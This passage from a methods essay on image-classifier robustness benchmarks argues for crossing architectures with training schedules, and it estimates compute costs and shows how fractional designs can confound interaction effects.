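| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 72.4 | 66.5 | 61.5 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 72.3 | 70.8 | 62.6 | 60.1 |

The longer recipe lowers the mCE by about ten points for ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50 but by only 0.1 for MobileNetV2. ResNet-50 therefore leads MobileNetV2 by 9.5 points under the shorter recipe and by 19.6 under the longer one. Both comparisons are fair in that the two networks had the same training, but the gap is about twice as large under the longer recipe.

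The recipe also changes how much S&D helps. For MobileNetV2, the gain rises from 1.3 points to 7.6, with pixelation alone accounting for 2.3 of the 7.6. For ResNet-50, it rises only from 4.3 to 5.0. The method's effect therefore depends on the combination of architecture and recipe, which an experiment that varied only one of them would miss.

The effects of two methods sometimes add up with little interaction. On ResNet-50 with the 90-epoch recipe, S&D lowers the mCE by 4.3 points, AugMix lowers it by 3.9, and the two together lower it by 8.6, close to the sum of 8.2. A researcher can only establish this by training all four combinations (neither method, each one alone, and both).

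Yang and colleagues also say that S&D helps convolutional networks most, and attribute this to those networks' reliance on texture. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between noise types, because they tested most of the convolutional networks on full ImageNet and the transformers on ImageNet-100, each with its own training procedure.

### A crossed design

These problems suggest a crossed design, in which every architecture is trained under every schedule. Two architectures and four conditions (clean images only, a rising schedule, a falling schedule and mixed severities) would give eight combinations.

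1. Test a released network first. Run the public ResNet-50 weights through the test pipeline and compare the error on each corruption type with the original benchmark. Yang and colleagues' training speed was 881 images per second, at which the 3.75 million pictures of ImageNet-C take 71 minutes, and testing is usually faster than training.
2. Train all eight combinations, with the same data, other augmentations and data pipeline. This costs at least eight runs, where a comparison of two published methods would cost none.
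3. Match the exposure of the three corrupted conditions by giving them the same corrupted pictures in different orders, and match the computation too. Storing random seeds for the corruptions costs almost nothing. Raj and Gandhi's schedule adds only 1% to training time, but SAM needs extra passes over the data for each update, so equal epochs would give it more computation.
4. Give each combination the same tuning budget, for example ten settings of the learning rate and the maximum severity. Choose among them on validation pictures with validation corruptions, and leave the test set alone. This step is the most expensive, at 80 runs.
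5. Train the chosen setting of each combination again with five new seeds, and report the mean and standard deviation. This takes 40 runs.
6. Test every network on the standard corruptions and on a dissimilar set such as ImageNet-C-bar. This costs only testing time.
7. Publish the clean error and the error for each corruption type at each severity. This is free once the tests are done.

Step 5 needs new seeds because tuning selects partly for lucky runs, as Wu and colleagues' search over pacing functions did. If single runs had a standard deviation of one point, the best of fifty equally good settings would beat the average by about 2.2 points. Retraining the chosen setting with new seeds removes that advantage.

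The dissimilar test set can change a conclusion even when the protocol is sound. Adding S&D to AugMix lowers ResNet-50's mCE from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C, but raises it from 74.8 to 75.4 on ImageNet-C-bar.

Errors at each severity can reveal effects that cancel in the average. When Wiemann and colleagues added impulse noise to a ViT trained with SAM, the average corruption error fell by only 0.3 points. But the error rose from 50.6% to 51.1% at severity 1 and fell from 78.5% to 77.2% at severity 5. These results favor using the noise for badly degraded images but not for mildly degraded ones.

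Detailed results also let readers catch mistakes. For ResNet-50 with SAM and Gaussian noise, Wiemann and colleagues report an error of 85.7% over all 15 corruption types and 86.4% without the three noise types. But the error on each noise type is above 90%, so including them cannot lower the average. The 15 separate errors average 87.6%, so adding Gaussian noise to SAM lowers the error by about one point instead of the reported 2.6.

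### Costs and partial versions

Tuning and final training together take 120 runs. Raj and Gandhi trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in 62 minutes on one V100 GPU. At that speed, the whole design takes 124 hours, a little over five days. Most research groups can manage this, so computing time is not a good reason to skip it at CIFAR scale.

A smaller budget supports narrower conclusions. The numerical limits below are based on an assumed standard deviation of one point across single runs, and they shrink in proportion if runs vary less.

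| What the researcher can afford | What the result can support |
|---|---|
| Published scores only | A choice between two complete packages, if both had the same test pipeline |
| Two architectures, one shared protocol | The gap between them under that protocol |
| Two architectures and two schedules, one run each | Average effects above about 2 points and interactions above about 4 |
| The same four combinations, four runs each | Average effects above about 1 point and interactions above about 2 |

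Crossing is efficient because the runs in all four combinations help estimate both the average effect of the schedule and that of the architecture. With $n$ runs per combination, the standard error of each average effect is $s/\sqrt n$, and that of the interaction is $2s/\sqrt n$. With only one run per combination, the researcher cannot estimate $s$ from the data and has to borrow an estimate from a similar experiment.

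If tuning takes too much compute, the researcher can use published default settings, and the conclusion then applies to those defaults. Without matched exposure, a difference between schedules can still help a user choose one, but it cannot show that order caused the difference. Without a dissimilar test set, the result applies to little beyond the benchmark's corruptions. Every version of the comparison should include the check on a released network, because it takes little compute and a failure can undermine all the other numbers.

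### The expense at ImageNet scale

Most groups don't have enough compute to do this on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues report 2,294 seconds per epoch for ResNet-50, so a 90-epoch run takes 57 hours on their hardware. The 120 runs would take 287 days. With a 600-epoch recipe at the same speed, each run would take 16 days.

Results from running the full design on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-100 may not hold on ImageNet. Wiemann and colleagues found that one noise type worked better for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and a different one for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues improved robustness on ImageNet-100 but saw almost no gain on the full dataset. Fine-tuning trained networks takes less compute than training from random weights, but it cannot show how a schedule affects early learning.

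Statisticians often save money by training only some of the combinations. With two architectures, two schedules and two augmentations, there are eight combinations, and a standard shortcut uses four of them, arranged so that each option appears twice. The shortcut assumes that interactions are small. Raj and Gandhi's MixUp results show what happens when they are not. Suppose that architectures A and B are equally robust and both would get exactly the errors in those results. The researcher trains A with both the schedule and MixUp (18.66%) and with neither (24.60%), and trains B with the schedule alone (17.58%) and with MixUp alone (19.00%). The averages are

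$$\frac{18.66+24.60}{2}=21.63\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{17.58+19.00}{2}=18.29.$$

B appears to be 3.34 points better than an identical network. The false lead is exactly half the interaction between the schedule and MixUp.

A better compromise is to use the small datasets to choose one promising schedule and one strong control, such as mixed-severity training, then train only those two on ImageNet with both architectures. With three seeds each, this requires 12 runs, which would take 29 days on Yang and colleagues' hardware or under four days on eight such machines. If single runs vary by one point, this is enough to detect average effects of a little over one point and interactions of a little over two points. Yang and colleagues' results show interactions between architecture and recipe that are several times larger than that.

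A group that can train only one of the architectures can still make its result useful to others by releasing its weights, its schedule and its error at each corruption severity. Another group could then train the missing combinations of architecture and schedule in the same pipeline. Until someone does, the result reflects the architecture and training protocol together, and readers cannot tell how much of the robustness comes from the architecture.
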